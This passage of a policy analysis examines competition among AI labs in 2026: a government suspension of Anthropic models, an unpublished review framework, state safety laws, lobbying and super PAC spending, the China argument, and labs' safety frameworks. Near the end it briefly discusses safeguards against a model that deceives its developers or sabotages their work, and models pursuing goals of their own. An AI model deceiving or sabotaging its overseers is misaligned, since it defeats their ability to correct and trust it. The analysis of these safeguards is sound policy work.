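| Only the order to Anthropic | 3, after which GPT-5.6 would have been on sale alone for 5 days |
| Both, as happened | 11 |

The order alone would have shortened Anthropic's 17-day head start by 14 days and then put OpenAI ahead. The government restored eight of those days by asking OpenAI to wait, although there is no sign that officials intended this. Together, the two limits shortened Anthropic's head start by six days. In that respect, the two separate limits worked somewhat like a general restriction.

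The order also barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using Mythos 5 until 26 June and Fable 5 until 30 June. AI labs use their own models for research and programming, so this may have slowed Anthropic's technical work as well as its sales. Rozenshtein warned that it might even keep away researchers the company needed to repair the safeguards. The request to OpenAI concerned outside customers and, as far as is publicly known, didn't stop its own staff from using GPT-5.6.

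No public figures show how many customers or how much market share Anthropic lost during the suspension. The Next Web wrote, without giving numbers, that paying customers were going elsewhere and that the competitive gap was widening by the day. Customers could also stay with Anthropic and use Opus 4.8. Greenberg Traurig advised businesses to find every internal tool that called the suspended models and to check any replacement before relying on it. That work gave businesses a reason to be wary of Anthropic's newest models, but switching to another company would have required similar work. OpenAI avoided this disruption because few customers had built anything on GPT-5.6 when the preview began.

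The longer-term damage may have been to customers' trust in all American labs. "You can't rely on something that could be switched off," the Deutsche Bank strategist Jim Reid said in Axios' *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry*. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, an economics think tank, expected buyers to see the same risk in future models from OpenAI and Google. Both made these forecasts soon after the order. The Axios article also noted that the suspension had a small financial benefit for Anthropic, since labs often sell access to their most expensive models at a loss in the first weeks. Anthropic's large share sale in the autumn suggests that investors did not think the suspension had done it lasting harm.

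Anthropic lost time as the provider of the best available model more than it lost its technical lead. Fable 5 ranked first in Artificial Analysis's evaluation while nobody could use it. OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had the best score yet on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of programming from the command line. On a test of hacking ability, OpenAI said Sol was competitive with April's Mythos Preview while using about a third as much output. Roytburg and Nolan wrote that Sol still seemed slightly behind Mythos 5. When Sol went on general release, Altman stressed its efficiency, citing a 54 per cent improvement on coding tasks (Quartz, 2026). He was competing on price as well as capability, and would probably have done so without the order.

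### Testing new models since July

The government's early access to new models soon extended beyond Anthropic and OpenAI. On 21 July Google said it had given the government its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). On 4 August officials presented the finished framework for evaluating AI models to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and others at the White House. The companies agreed to it, but the administration decided not to publish it.

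Most of what is known about the rulebook's terms comes from *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026). The rulebook reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, though a person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either condition. Developers can give officials from several agencies a nearly finished model to review for up to 30 days. During that time, the model stays in a high-security environment, and the developer's own employees have limited access to it.

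The limit on employees' use of a new model could matter more to competition than the 30-day wait to sell it. A lab loses revenue during the wait, but if its researchers can't use the model either, it also loses help with building the next one. That would set back Anthropic or OpenAI, which rely heavily on their own models for research, more than a company that uses AI less. The rule may have a good safety reason, since an unreleased model was involved in OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face that summer.

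Open-weight models appear to fall outside the framework, so their developers avoid the wait, which helps them catch up with the leading closed labs. But some of these developers fear that customers will prefer models that the government has reviewed, and even companies that work with open weights did not know whether they could volunteer for a review. Smaller labs also complained that only a handful of companies had been present when officials explained the rules. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations objected to governing such an important technology with "secret, voluntary rules".

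CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on September 10 that the framework was still unpublished. Later that month, six AI and chip companies signed an accord at the White House, but it was also voluntary. By early December, Congress had passed no law requiring federal approval for a new model.

A lab can therefore still legally refuse a review. If its rivals each wait 30 days and it doesn't, it gains a month on them, so a purely voluntary arrangement would be hard to sustain. But the Commerce Department can send an "is informed" letter, and every lab has seen what one did to Fable 5. That threat gives the labs some assurance that their rivals will also submit to reviews. They would be more assured if they knew which models the government would act against, and if officials applied the same test to each company.

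## Lobbying over state and federal AI laws

Congress could still replace the government's informal reviews with a law that binds every lab, but California, New York and Illinois acted first. The labs lobbied over each state's bill and over whether federal law should preempt state laws. Anthropic cautiously approved of state safety laws at first and now asks for stricter ones. OpenAI opposed the first major state bill and supported the latest. However, its president helped fund a campaign group that wants a federal law to override all the state laws.

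### How the labs' positions changed

OpenAI, Google and Meta all objected to California's SB 1047 in 2024. OpenAI's letter of 21 August warned that the bill would drive engineers out of the state. Meta, which published the weights of its Llama models, argued that developers would stop releasing open models if they had to answer for what other people did with them. Anthropic at first asked legislators to remove several provisions, including one that let the state penalise a developer before any harm had occurred, and legislators made many of the changes. On the same day as OpenAI's letter, Dario Amodei wrote to Governor Newsom that the bill's "benefits likely outweigh its costs", though he added that Anthropic was not certain of this.

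Anthropic endorsed the replacement bill, SB 53, in September 2025. It would have preferred a federal law but argued that "powerful AI advancements won't wait for consensus in Washington". A month earlier, OpenAI had written to Newsom asking that California treat a lab as compliant if it had signed the EU's code of practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had already done both, so the change would have spared it most of the extra work. Meta, which had just refused to sign the code, set up a campaign group for California elections that August, saying that the state's approach to regulation could "stifle innovation".

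In June 2025, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said New York's RAISE Act was too broad and that he worried about its effect on smaller companies. Governor Kathy Hochul then negotiated a version closer to California's law, which Anthropic and OpenAI both supported, and signed it in December.

The two labs disagreed again in April 2026, when they backed opposing Illinois bills on liability for disasters caused by AI models (Munis, 2026). OpenAI supported SB 3444, which would have limited the liability of frontier developers. The rival bill, SB 3261, would have set up a system for reporting risks that could kill or seriously injure 50 or more people. It would also have made developers liable if a model caused a child's death, injury or severe emotional distress. Experts told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's preferred bill was markedly weak and unlikely to pass.

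A third bill, SB 315, became the state's main AI safety law instead. Legislators and lobbyists negotiated it, and it left out the child-protection duties in a House bill that Anthropic had supported, according to Capitol News Illinois. OpenAI and Anthropic both backed SB 315, and the House passed it 110–0, the local radio station My Rewind 93.5 reported. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) notes that it is the first state law to require outside audits of large frontier developers. Google, xAI and Meta did not respond to requests for comment on the bill, according to a news report reposted on longform.social.

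OpenAI accepted a yearly outside audit in Illinois two years after opposing California's SB 1047, which also required one. Unlike the Illinois bill, SB 1047 would also have required a way to shut a model down completely. It is unclear whether OpenAI now favors audits, since Alex Bores, who co-wrote the RAISE Act, has accused the company of fighting such proposals in several states.

### Preemption

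In its March 2025 submission on the White House's planned AI Action Plan, OpenAI asked for federal preemption of state AI laws. Labs would get relief from state rules in return for cooperating voluntarily with the federal government. In its own submission, Google also favoured overriding state laws on frontier models. That May, the House passed a bill that included a ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and the Financial Times reported that lobbyists for Google, Meta, Amazon and Microsoft were urging the Senate to pass the ban too. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the ban "far too blunt an instrument" in the New York Times. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

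Anthropic does not object to preemption as such. Public First Action, an advocacy group it funds, opposes overriding state laws "unless Congress enacts stronger safeguards", as Anthropic (2026) wrote when announcing its first donation to the group. That condition would rule out, for example, a federal law that overrode Illinois's SB 315 and provided only for voluntary testing, because the state's audits would end and nothing stronger would replace them. OpenAI's 2025 proposal would have allowed that exchange.

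OpenAI has since sought a single set of rules through state laws. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that the three state laws have nearly identical definitions, requirements and enforcement, and that OpenAI has endorsed them as the basis of a national standard, an approach it calls "reverse federalism". Capitol News Illinois reported that Illinois legislators were seeking a "de facto" national standard "at the urging of industry lobbyists". If enough large states pass similar laws, a lab can write one set of documents for all of them, even if Congress does not act.

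### Costs that rivals escape

SB 1047 and the later state laws covered all the big American labs. A lab may oppose a law because its competitors won't have to obey it, but that explains little about opposition among these labs.

Competition from foreign labs better explains OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047. OpenAI named China as the competitor in its 2024 letter, and did so at length in its 2025 submission to the White House. Illinois would struggle to audit a Chinese lab that publishes its weights and has no staff, office or customers in the state. But if Chinese competition were OpenAI's main concern, it should have opposed Illinois's SB 315 as well, because Chinese labs escape that law as easily as they would have escaped SB 1047.

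OpenAI's change of position fits a more ordinary motive, reducing compliance costs. A company subject to fifty different state laws needs legal advice on each one, so its costs fall when states copy each other. OpenAI would have this motive even if it had no competitors. Its request that California accept the EU code also fits this motive, though the request would have helped it compete, since labs that had not signed the code would have had more work to do.

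### Rules that stop careful labs from being undercut

A lab that spends time on safety may want a law that makes its rivals do the same. Anthropic gave this reason when it endorsed SB 53. It argued that without such a law, labs with increasingly powerful models could face "growing incentives to dial back their own safety and disclosure programs" in order to compete. This is a collective action problem as Askell and her co-authors used the term. Anthropic's argument is the clearest statement from any of these labs that rivalry affects which laws it wants.

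Anthropic has since asked for more. In July 2026, it wrote that "transparency alone is insufficient" and that governments should be able to check labs' safety claims, impose civil penalties and "slow or block the deployment" of models that pose a serious risk of catastrophe (Anthropic, 2026). It published this three weeks after the government lifted its recent block on Fable 5. A lab that only wanted to avoid delays would probably not have asked for governments to have a permanent power to impose them. Anthropic may have expected to fare better under a power that had published criteria and also applied to OpenAI and Google than it had under the informal one.

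The statements fit a sincere belief in the danger equally well. A lab that thinks frontier models might cause a catastrophe would ask for binding rules even if its lead were secure, because it would still worry about what others might build. The two motives would lead to different choices only if Anthropic had to choose between a strict rule that bound it alone and no rule at all. In February 2026 it accepted a disadvantage that its rivals did not share when it refused the Pentagon's terms, which counts in favour of sincerity. However, that dispute concerned two particular uses of its models, not the pace of development.

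OpenAI's support for SB 315 is weaker evidence of this motive, because a company gives up little by backing a bill that passes 110–0, and taking part in the negotiations lets it influence the details. However, OpenAI reportedly supported the bill throughout its passage, so it did not simply wait to see which side would win.

### The charge that labs want to hold back competitors

Large companies sometimes ask for regulation because small ones can't afford it. Reed (2026), in *Pritzker signs AI regulation critics say harms innovation, ‘picks winners’*, reports that critics made a similar complaint about Illinois's law, SB 315, accusing it of "picking winners". OpenAI and Anthropic supported the law, while a trade group that represents other AI companies opposed it. One would expect this if the two leaders stood to gain from the law at the expense of other companies.

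The charge is hard to sustain for start-ups, because SB 315 applies only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. The law firm Akerman estimates that this covers perhaps a dozen companies. OpenAI has to pay for an audit that a start-up with $20 million in revenue doesn't need, which suggests that the law slightly helps small companies against large ones. Anthropic has also denied wanting to hold back "smaller or less well-resourced developers" and says that transparency rules should cover only the most powerful models.

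The law could still burden a company just above the threshold more than a much larger one. A hypothetical $5 million audit would cost 1% of revenue for a company with $500 million in revenue, and 0.01% for one with $50 billion. A company just below the threshold might even delay growing past it. These effects favour the leading companies, but they are small.

Anthropic might have gained more from the child-safety duties that were left out of SB 315. ChatGPT has a much larger consumer audience than Claude, so making developers liable for harm to children would probably have cost OpenAI more. By the same reasoning, OpenAI had more to gain from a bill that limited liability. Each lab backed the bill that suited its business, but no public document shows that either chose its bill for that reason, and many people with no stake in either company want chatbots to be safe for children.

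The charge is stronger for open-weight developers. A lab that sells access to a model on its own servers can fix it or withdraw it in an evening, as Anthropic did with Fable 5, but nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. If Congress gave officials the power to block dangerous models, the officials would have good reason to be strictest with open-weight releases, and closed labs such as Anthropic would lose some of their cheapest competitors. Stokel-Walker (2026) points out in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that the big American labs are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models reduce their commercial advantage.

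Timing alone is weak evidence of a motive, since models have also become more capable over the same period, which would give an honest lab more to warn about. Anthropic was also asking for rules in 2024, when Chinese models were less of a commercial threat. A better indication would be whether the leading labs support safety rules that open-weight developers can meet, such as testing before release, or insist on rules they can't meet, such as a requirement to be able to recall a model. The state laws that OpenAI and Anthropic supported centre on disclosure, incident reports and audits, which open-weight developers can manage.

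### What the campaign groups spent

Both camps also tried to influence which legislators were elected. Each backs a network of super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which began in August 2025, favors light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its main donors include Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, whose venture capital firm has invested in OpenAI and many other AI companies. Each gave $25 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among its largest donors. Public First, which began a few months later to oppose Leading the Future, supports stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic.

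Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, the network's advocacy arm, in February 2026 and another $20 million in July. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) described the first gift as help for candidates, but Anthropic says neither donation can be used to influence an election. This restriction matters less than it seems, because a group that gets $40 million for public education can spend more of its other money on campaigns. Amodei also gave the network $1 million of his own money, with no known restriction on its use in elections.

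Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, including $20 million in the previous ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Anthropic had supplied at most a quarter of that total, because it did not make its second gift until three weeks later.

The networks concentrated their money on Bores, who ran in June in the Democratic primary for a congressional seat in Manhattan. By Stan's figures, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, counted $21.3 million from the two networks, 42 per cent of everything they spent on primaries. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future kept Bores, who helped write the RAISE Act, out of Congress,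 but did not get an opponent of such laws in his place.

According to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026), the groups backed by OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz wanted to punish legislators who pushed state AI rules, such as Bores, as well as block the rules themselves. Other legislators might avoid the subject if they saw a colleague lose his race over it. The cryptocurrency industry had used the same approach in 2024. But organisers on the other side said their donations surged in response to the attacks on Bores.

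### How they fared in November

By the general election, the AI groups had become cautious. Sledge found that only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general election races. Leading the Future spent about $10 million, mostly on safe seats. Its only competitive race was for the Senate in South Carolina, where it backed the Republican Darline Graham. Stan put its spending there at $4.8 million, while *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) counted nearly $4.1 million over the primary runoff and the general election. Graham lost to the Democrat Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline".

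Public First had mixed results. It spent $600,000 opposing Gabe Evans, a Republican congressman in Colorado, who lost his seat. It also spent $960,000 helping Rhett Marques win a Republican primary in Alabama, but he lost the general election. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, Hashim (2026) judged that the safety groups "won big" and the industry groups did poorly. White's results are less clear-cut, and most Republicans lost regardless of which side of the AI dispute had backed them.

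The Democrats won in a landslide, so these results are poor evidence of what the money achieved. Hashim thought that AI had not decided people's votes except in some local races and ballot measures. Voters were clearly thinking about AI when they rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures, but both networks campaigned mainly on other issues. Sam Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

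AI super PACs spent $79 million across 68 seats. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counted more than $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and to groups that do not disclose their donors. It argued that companies usually get the policies they pay for and that the public's concerns lose out. But that total combines money from donors who wanted opposite things. Leading the Future and Public First spent much of their money countering each other, so their donors could not all get the policies they wanted.

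The spending shows rivalry between two groups of donors more clearly than rivalry between two labs. Andreessen and Horowitz have reason to dislike AI regulation whatever OpenAI wants, because their firm owns stakes in many companies. OpenAI even supported the RAISE Act, though Leading the Future attacked Bores for writing it. The evidence does not show whether Brockman's donations reflect his own views or let OpenAI support a law in public while its president helped punish the law's author.

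*Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) lists the FRONTIER Act, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, among several federal bills under discussion in October. After the election, Hashim predicted that a stronger bill would pass in early 2027, with mandatory testing and approval for the most powerful models and narrower preemption of state laws. He also expected AI companies to soften their opposition to avoid upsetting the new majority. President Trump would still have to sign the bill, and he has often objected that rules would help China.

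### The argument that restrictions help China

Labs, investors and officials have all argued that restricting American labs would hand the lead in AI to China. The argument has four premises, and it fails if any of them is false:

- Chinese labs are close behind American ones.
- The proposed rule would slow American labs.
- China does not restrict its own labs to a similar degree.
- It matters a great deal who leads, and by how much.

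There is good evidence that the gap between American and Chinese models is small. OpenAI told the White House in March 2025 that DeepSeek's progress showed "our lead is not wide and is narrowing". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, estimated the gap at about six months in January 2026, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown*. In May 2026, Anthropic's *2028* still put American models "at least several months ahead". Epoch AI puts the average gap since 2023 at seven months. Users notice less of a difference than these figures might suggest. Based on the Elo ratings of March 2026, people would have preferred Anthropic's best model to Alibaba's about 58% of the time.

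Those estimates compare models that the public or selected customers can use. Labs often have better models in development, so the gap between the best private models could be longer or shorter. Anthropic also expects the gap in compute to widen, citing an analysis projecting that Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. If compute matters as much as Anthropic thinks, a small lead today may not keep shrinking.

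Some rules would slow American labs more than others. The three state laws require documents, incident reports and, in Illinois, an audit, but none makes a lab wait for permission to train a model. Even the safety tests whose cost was estimated on Astral Codex Ten would be cheap compared with a training run. OpenAI and Anthropic probably would not have supported SB 315 if they had expected it to delay them by months.

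Some rules would cause a real delay, but their effect on the American lead over China depends on whether they delay releases or slow research. Suppose American labs are seven months ahead. If officials hold every new model for 30 days and research continues as usual, the lead in released models falls to six months and stays there. If a rule instead slows research by a tenth, the lead disappears after 70 months, or almost six years. If it halves the pace of research, the lead is gone in 14 months. A pause in training or a severe limit on compute could therefore plausibly let China catch up. A fixed wait before each release could not do so on its own, unless the lab's own researchers were also barred from using the new model during the wait.

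Even these figures are based on the assumption that Chinese labs would continue at full speed while American ones slowed. There is reason to doubt this, because Anthropic says in its essay that Chinese labs stay close partly by distilling American models through fraudulent accounts. A lab can't distill a model until it is available, so if American labs released their models a month later, Chinese labs would also have to wait for the part of their progress that depends on copying.

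### Chinese rules and the value of a lead

Anthropic has fairly strong evidence that Chinese labs take less care. Only three of the top 13 Chinese labs had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and none had disclosed tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear dangers. In a US government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking technique, compared with 8 per cent for American models.

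China also restricts its own labs. Since 2023 it has required companies to register public chatbots and submit them to a security assessment, though mainly to control political content. In 2026 it barred Manus's founders from leaving the country and undid their company's sale. The United States also heavily restricts Chinese labs' access to chips. Executives at the labs name the chip shortage as one of their main constraints, and in November the Commerce Department moved to stop the labs from renting restricted chips abroad. Washington can therefore slow Chinese labs while regulating American ones, a possibility missing from the simple version of the argument.

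Anthropic's essay is the fullest statement from a lab on the value of a lead over China. Anthropic warns that the Chinese government could use advanced AI for surveillance, repression and cyberattacks. It argues that if a Chinese lab had built a model like Mythos Preview first, Beijing would have been the first to have a system that can find and combine software flaws by itself. It estimates that tighter export controls and action against distillation could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028. Democracies could use that time to set rules and fix weaknesses before China had similar models.

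According to the same essay, the word "race" gives a "false impression that there is a finish line". Without one, losing a month is a setback but not a defeat. Anthropic's range starts at 12 months, so a one-month loss would still leave at least 11. People who expect AI to start improving itself very quickly would value each month more, because a small lead at the right moment might become permanent. Much of the disagreement is about whether AI will improve itself that quickly, which can't be determined from the size of today's gap.

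In its 2025 submission, OpenAI cited the threat from China to argue for relief from state laws, while Anthropic cited it to argue for export controls and continued to ask for binding rules at home. Anthropic wrote in its essay that a neck-and-neck race could push labs to skip safety measures and make governments "reluctant to enact policies" that encourage responsible development. On this view, a longer lead gives the United States time to regulate, so a government that refused to regulate in order to protect its lead would give up one of the lead's main benefits.

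### What the June limits added

The Trump administration has accepted the China argument only some of the time. In May 2026 the president delayed an order on voluntary testing, saying he did not want to threaten America's lead over China. Within weeks the Commerce Department took Fable 5 off the market. A White House spokesman, Kush Desai, then called the United States "by far the world leader" in AI. If he is right, the country could accept some delay without losing its lead.

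Reactions abroad suggested that a sudden restriction can send foreign customers to Chinese labs even if it doesn't slow American research. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said the suspension showed the danger of relying too much on particular models. Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment told Axios that Chinese models would be "an attractive back-up" for some purposes, especially open ones, which customers can run themselves. He added that no other country was close enough in chips or data centres to make the administration reconsider. The risk of losing customers is an argument against unpredictable orders, since a published rule that gave customers notice would do much less to drive them away.

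### Who gains from the argument

The companies that warn about China would also profit from the policies they propose. OpenAI would have fewer laws to follow under the federal preemption it asked for in 2025. Anthropic competes with Chinese models that cost less, and the export controls it supports would weaken the labs that make them. The controls might also leave more chips for American labs to buy. Neither company's interest makes its argument false, and many officials and researchers with no financial stake share the concern. But the companies' estimates of the gap with China should be checked against independent ones, which in this case are similar.

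Anthropic's support for export controls is weak evidence of its sincerity, because the controls restrict its competitors and barely restrict Anthropic. Its request that governments be able to block dangerous models is better evidence, because one of Anthropic's own models might be among the first they block.

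## Promises to stop or slow down that depend on rivals

Labs also restrict themselves through safety frameworks, in which they promise to add safeguards, delay a release or stop development if a model becomes too dangerous. A lab that keeps such a promise alone is in much the same position as a lab under a government restriction that applies only to it, because its rivals can keep working while it waits. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all made parts of their promises depend on what their competitors do.

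### OpenAI's clause on careless rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three capabilities: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, hacking, and speeding up AI research. A model that reaches the "High" level in any of them needs strong safeguards before release. At the "Critical" level, OpenAI also requires safeguards during development, and it promises to "halt further development" until it has specified those safeguards.

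The competitor clause applies if another developer builds or releases a model at either level without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" this, it may lower its own requirements for that kind of capability, on three conditions:

- It judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

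There is a sensible reason for such a clause. If a rival releases a model that helps anyone break into computer systems, a criminal whom OpenAI turns away can use that model instead. OpenAI's filters then prevent fewer attacks but still hinder honest security researchers. The reasoning is weaker if the rival's model is less capable, or if the rival fixes it a month later.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to the clause as soon as it came out. The requirement to stay more protective than the rival is a weak limit, because the rival may be doing very little. If the rival's filters stop half of all dangerous requests and OpenAI's stop 95 per cent, OpenAI could let its rate fall to 51 per cent and still meet the requirement. The condition on overall risk matters more, and OpenAI itself decides whether it has met that condition.

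Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions without the clause. Before a release, a group of OpenAI's leaders assesses whether the safeguards are sufficient, and it considers the "baseline risk from other deployments", among other things. OpenAI does not have to announce that a competitor's model influenced this assessment. The clause also covers the Critical level, so OpenAI could perhaps use it to soften even its promise to halt development.

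### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic had made a stronger promise than OpenAI but withdrew it in February 2026. Its earlier policy set out the safeguards it would need at each level of capability, and *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, describes that policy as including a commitment to pause development. The promise did not depend on whether other labs would do the same.

The third version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of other companies from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says of the industry-wide recommendations that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally" because of a collective action problem. If one lab paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the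 lab that paused would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

Some promises to delay remain, but they depend on competitors. They apply to "highly capable" models, which for now means models that could produce two years' worth of AI progress, measured at the 2018–2024 rate, in one year.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
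|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and there is clear evidence that no competitor is close | To delay development and release until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer thinks it has a significant lead |
| There is strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument | To match or exceed their overall level of protection, and to delay if it has to |
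| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
| The race is close and at least one competitor is careless | No promise to delay |

Anthropic does not list the last situation, but it can be inferred from what the others leave out. It is also the most likely one, because any lab tends to hold the lead only briefly. Anthropic promises only as much delay as its lead allows, like the strongest team in Armstrong and colleagues' race model when capabilities are public.

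The new policy makes it harder for managers to use rivals as an excuse. If a decision relies heavily on the argument that other labs' models are just as dangerous, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must both approve it. Anthropic must also publish what it knows about its competitors' models and safeguards, and describe what it did to encourage regulation.

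### Critics' replies and other explanations

According to the blogger thezvi's post *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely thought it had broken its word. Some concluded that no lab's safety commitments could be relied on. Thezvi also asks why any other company should make a commitment that Anthropic couldn't keep. One critic recalled Anthropic's employees saying repeatedly that the policy was binding and that people should hold the company accountable.

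Anthropic can fairly reply that an honest policy is better than a promise it expects to break. In April it clarified in the policy that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause is appropriate (Anthropic, 2026). The clarification doesn't answer the critics, since a company is free to pause without any policy, and the old promise was valuable because other people could rely on it. Anthropic had revised the policy twice more by the end of May, but the changes it lists do not restore the promise.

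Anthropic itself gave rivals as the reason, which is unusually direct evidence. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. Competition is a weaker explanation for the timing, since Anthropic had faced strong rivals for years. Two weeks before the change, the company wrote that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. Under the old policy, crossing it would have required Anthropic to show how it had dealt with the risk of models pursuing goals of their own, so the policy was close to becoming much more demanding.

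The new policy also took effect on the day that Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum over the Pentagon's use of Claude. The timing was probably a coincidence, because fully rewriting a policy takes much longer than a day and the Pentagon's demands concerned surveillance and weapons, not pauses in development.

### Google's comparison with other models

Google DeepMind's approach is less conspicuous because the company considers rivals as part of its ordinary risk assessment. Under Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, the company decides whether a model's remaining risk of misuse is acceptable partly by looking at other publicly available models. Google reasons that its own release probably adds little risk if those models are similarly capable and have few safeguards. It can also judge its protection of model weights adequate if that protection matches what others do for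 similar models.

If OpenAI invokes its clause, it must stay more protective than the careless rival, whereas Google's comparison sets no such minimum. Google also warns that some safeguards are much less valuable to society unless all the relevant companies adopt them. This is plausible for protecting model weights, since a spy who can't steal one lab's model can try another's. It is less true of chatbot filters, which still limit misuse by the people who use that chatbot.

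### How the frameworks became enforceable

Until 2026, a lab that broke its own framework mostly risked embarrassment. California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The law's text, from AGORA's archive of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), allows a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation, though only the state's attorney general can sue. A developer may change its framework, but it must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith.

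New York and Illinois have also legislated on safety frameworks, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Laws of this kind let developers choose how strict their frameworks will be. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, said SB 53's minimum was to "just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it.

OpenAI and Anthropic have each written a second document for legal purposes. OpenAI describes its *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under SB 53 and also uses it as its public summary for the EU code of practice. The document has no competitor clause. Anthropic has a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and calls its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. So the clause that lets OpenAI lower its safeguards and the pause promise that Anthropic withdrew were outside the documents the companies use to comply with the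 law.

This division weakens Anthropic's claim, made when it published its compliance framework, that SB 53 would ensure labs couldn't abandon their commitments "quietly" as competition intensified. Less than two months after the law took effect, Anthropic dropped its best-known commitment. It did so openly and explained why, but SB 53 probably wouldn't have stopped it from dropping the commitment quietly, because the commitment was in the voluntary document.

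### An example: a rival releases a dangerous model

Suppose a rival releases, without safeguards, a model that can carry out cyberattacks by itself. OpenAI confirms this, announces it is invoking its clause, and switches off a filter that had blocked some hacking requests. Whether OpenAI has broken SB 53 depends mainly on its Frontier Governance Framework, under which it does not deploy a model if the remaining risk is above an acceptable level.

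OpenAI would probably be within the law if it reassessed the model without the filter and had good grounds to find the risk still acceptable. It could consider the rival's model, since its legal framework lists "insights from other deployed models" among the sources for a risk assessment. If it found the risk unacceptable and kept selling the model, it would break its own framework. The competitor clause would be a poor defence, because it is in a different document.

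Meeting the clause's conditions would not guarantee that the risk was acceptable under the legal framework either. The Preparedness Framework defines "severe harm" as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. SB 53 covers incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. If switching off the filter made a $5 billion cyberattack more likely, the risk covered by SB 53 would rise, but OpenAI could still conclude that the risk of severe harm hadn't changed.

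OpenAI could also rewrite its legal framework to permit the change. SB 53 would require it to publish and justify the new version, but not to get anyone's approval. The law is unclear on whether a new version applies before the lab publishes it, so a lab might argue that it could lower a safeguard immediately and justify the change 30 days later.

A lab that put a competitor clause in its legal framework would have more freedom, because using the clause properly would count as following the framework. But the clause's conditions would also become enforceable. If the lab had promised a public announcement and then lowered a safeguard in secret, the attorney general could sue over the missing announcement alone. A $1 million penalty might not deter the lab, since a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue takes in that amount about every ten and a half minutes.

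### One complaint and one investigation

The first public accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that Altman said was the company's first to reach the High level for hacking. In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, Nolan (2026) reports that the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing the model without the extra protections its framework required against a model that deceives its developers or sabotages their work.

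OpenAI replied that it needed those protections only for a model that could also act on its own over long periods, which it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do. It admitted that the wording of its Preparedness Framework was ambiguous. The framework's list of safeguards for High hacking ability includes protections against a misaligned model, at least for large-scale use inside the company, and does not mention autonomy. But the description of the risk, next to that list, includes the words "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy. The Midas Project's reading therefore seems more natural, but OpenAI's is not absurd. OpenAI also admitted that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes.

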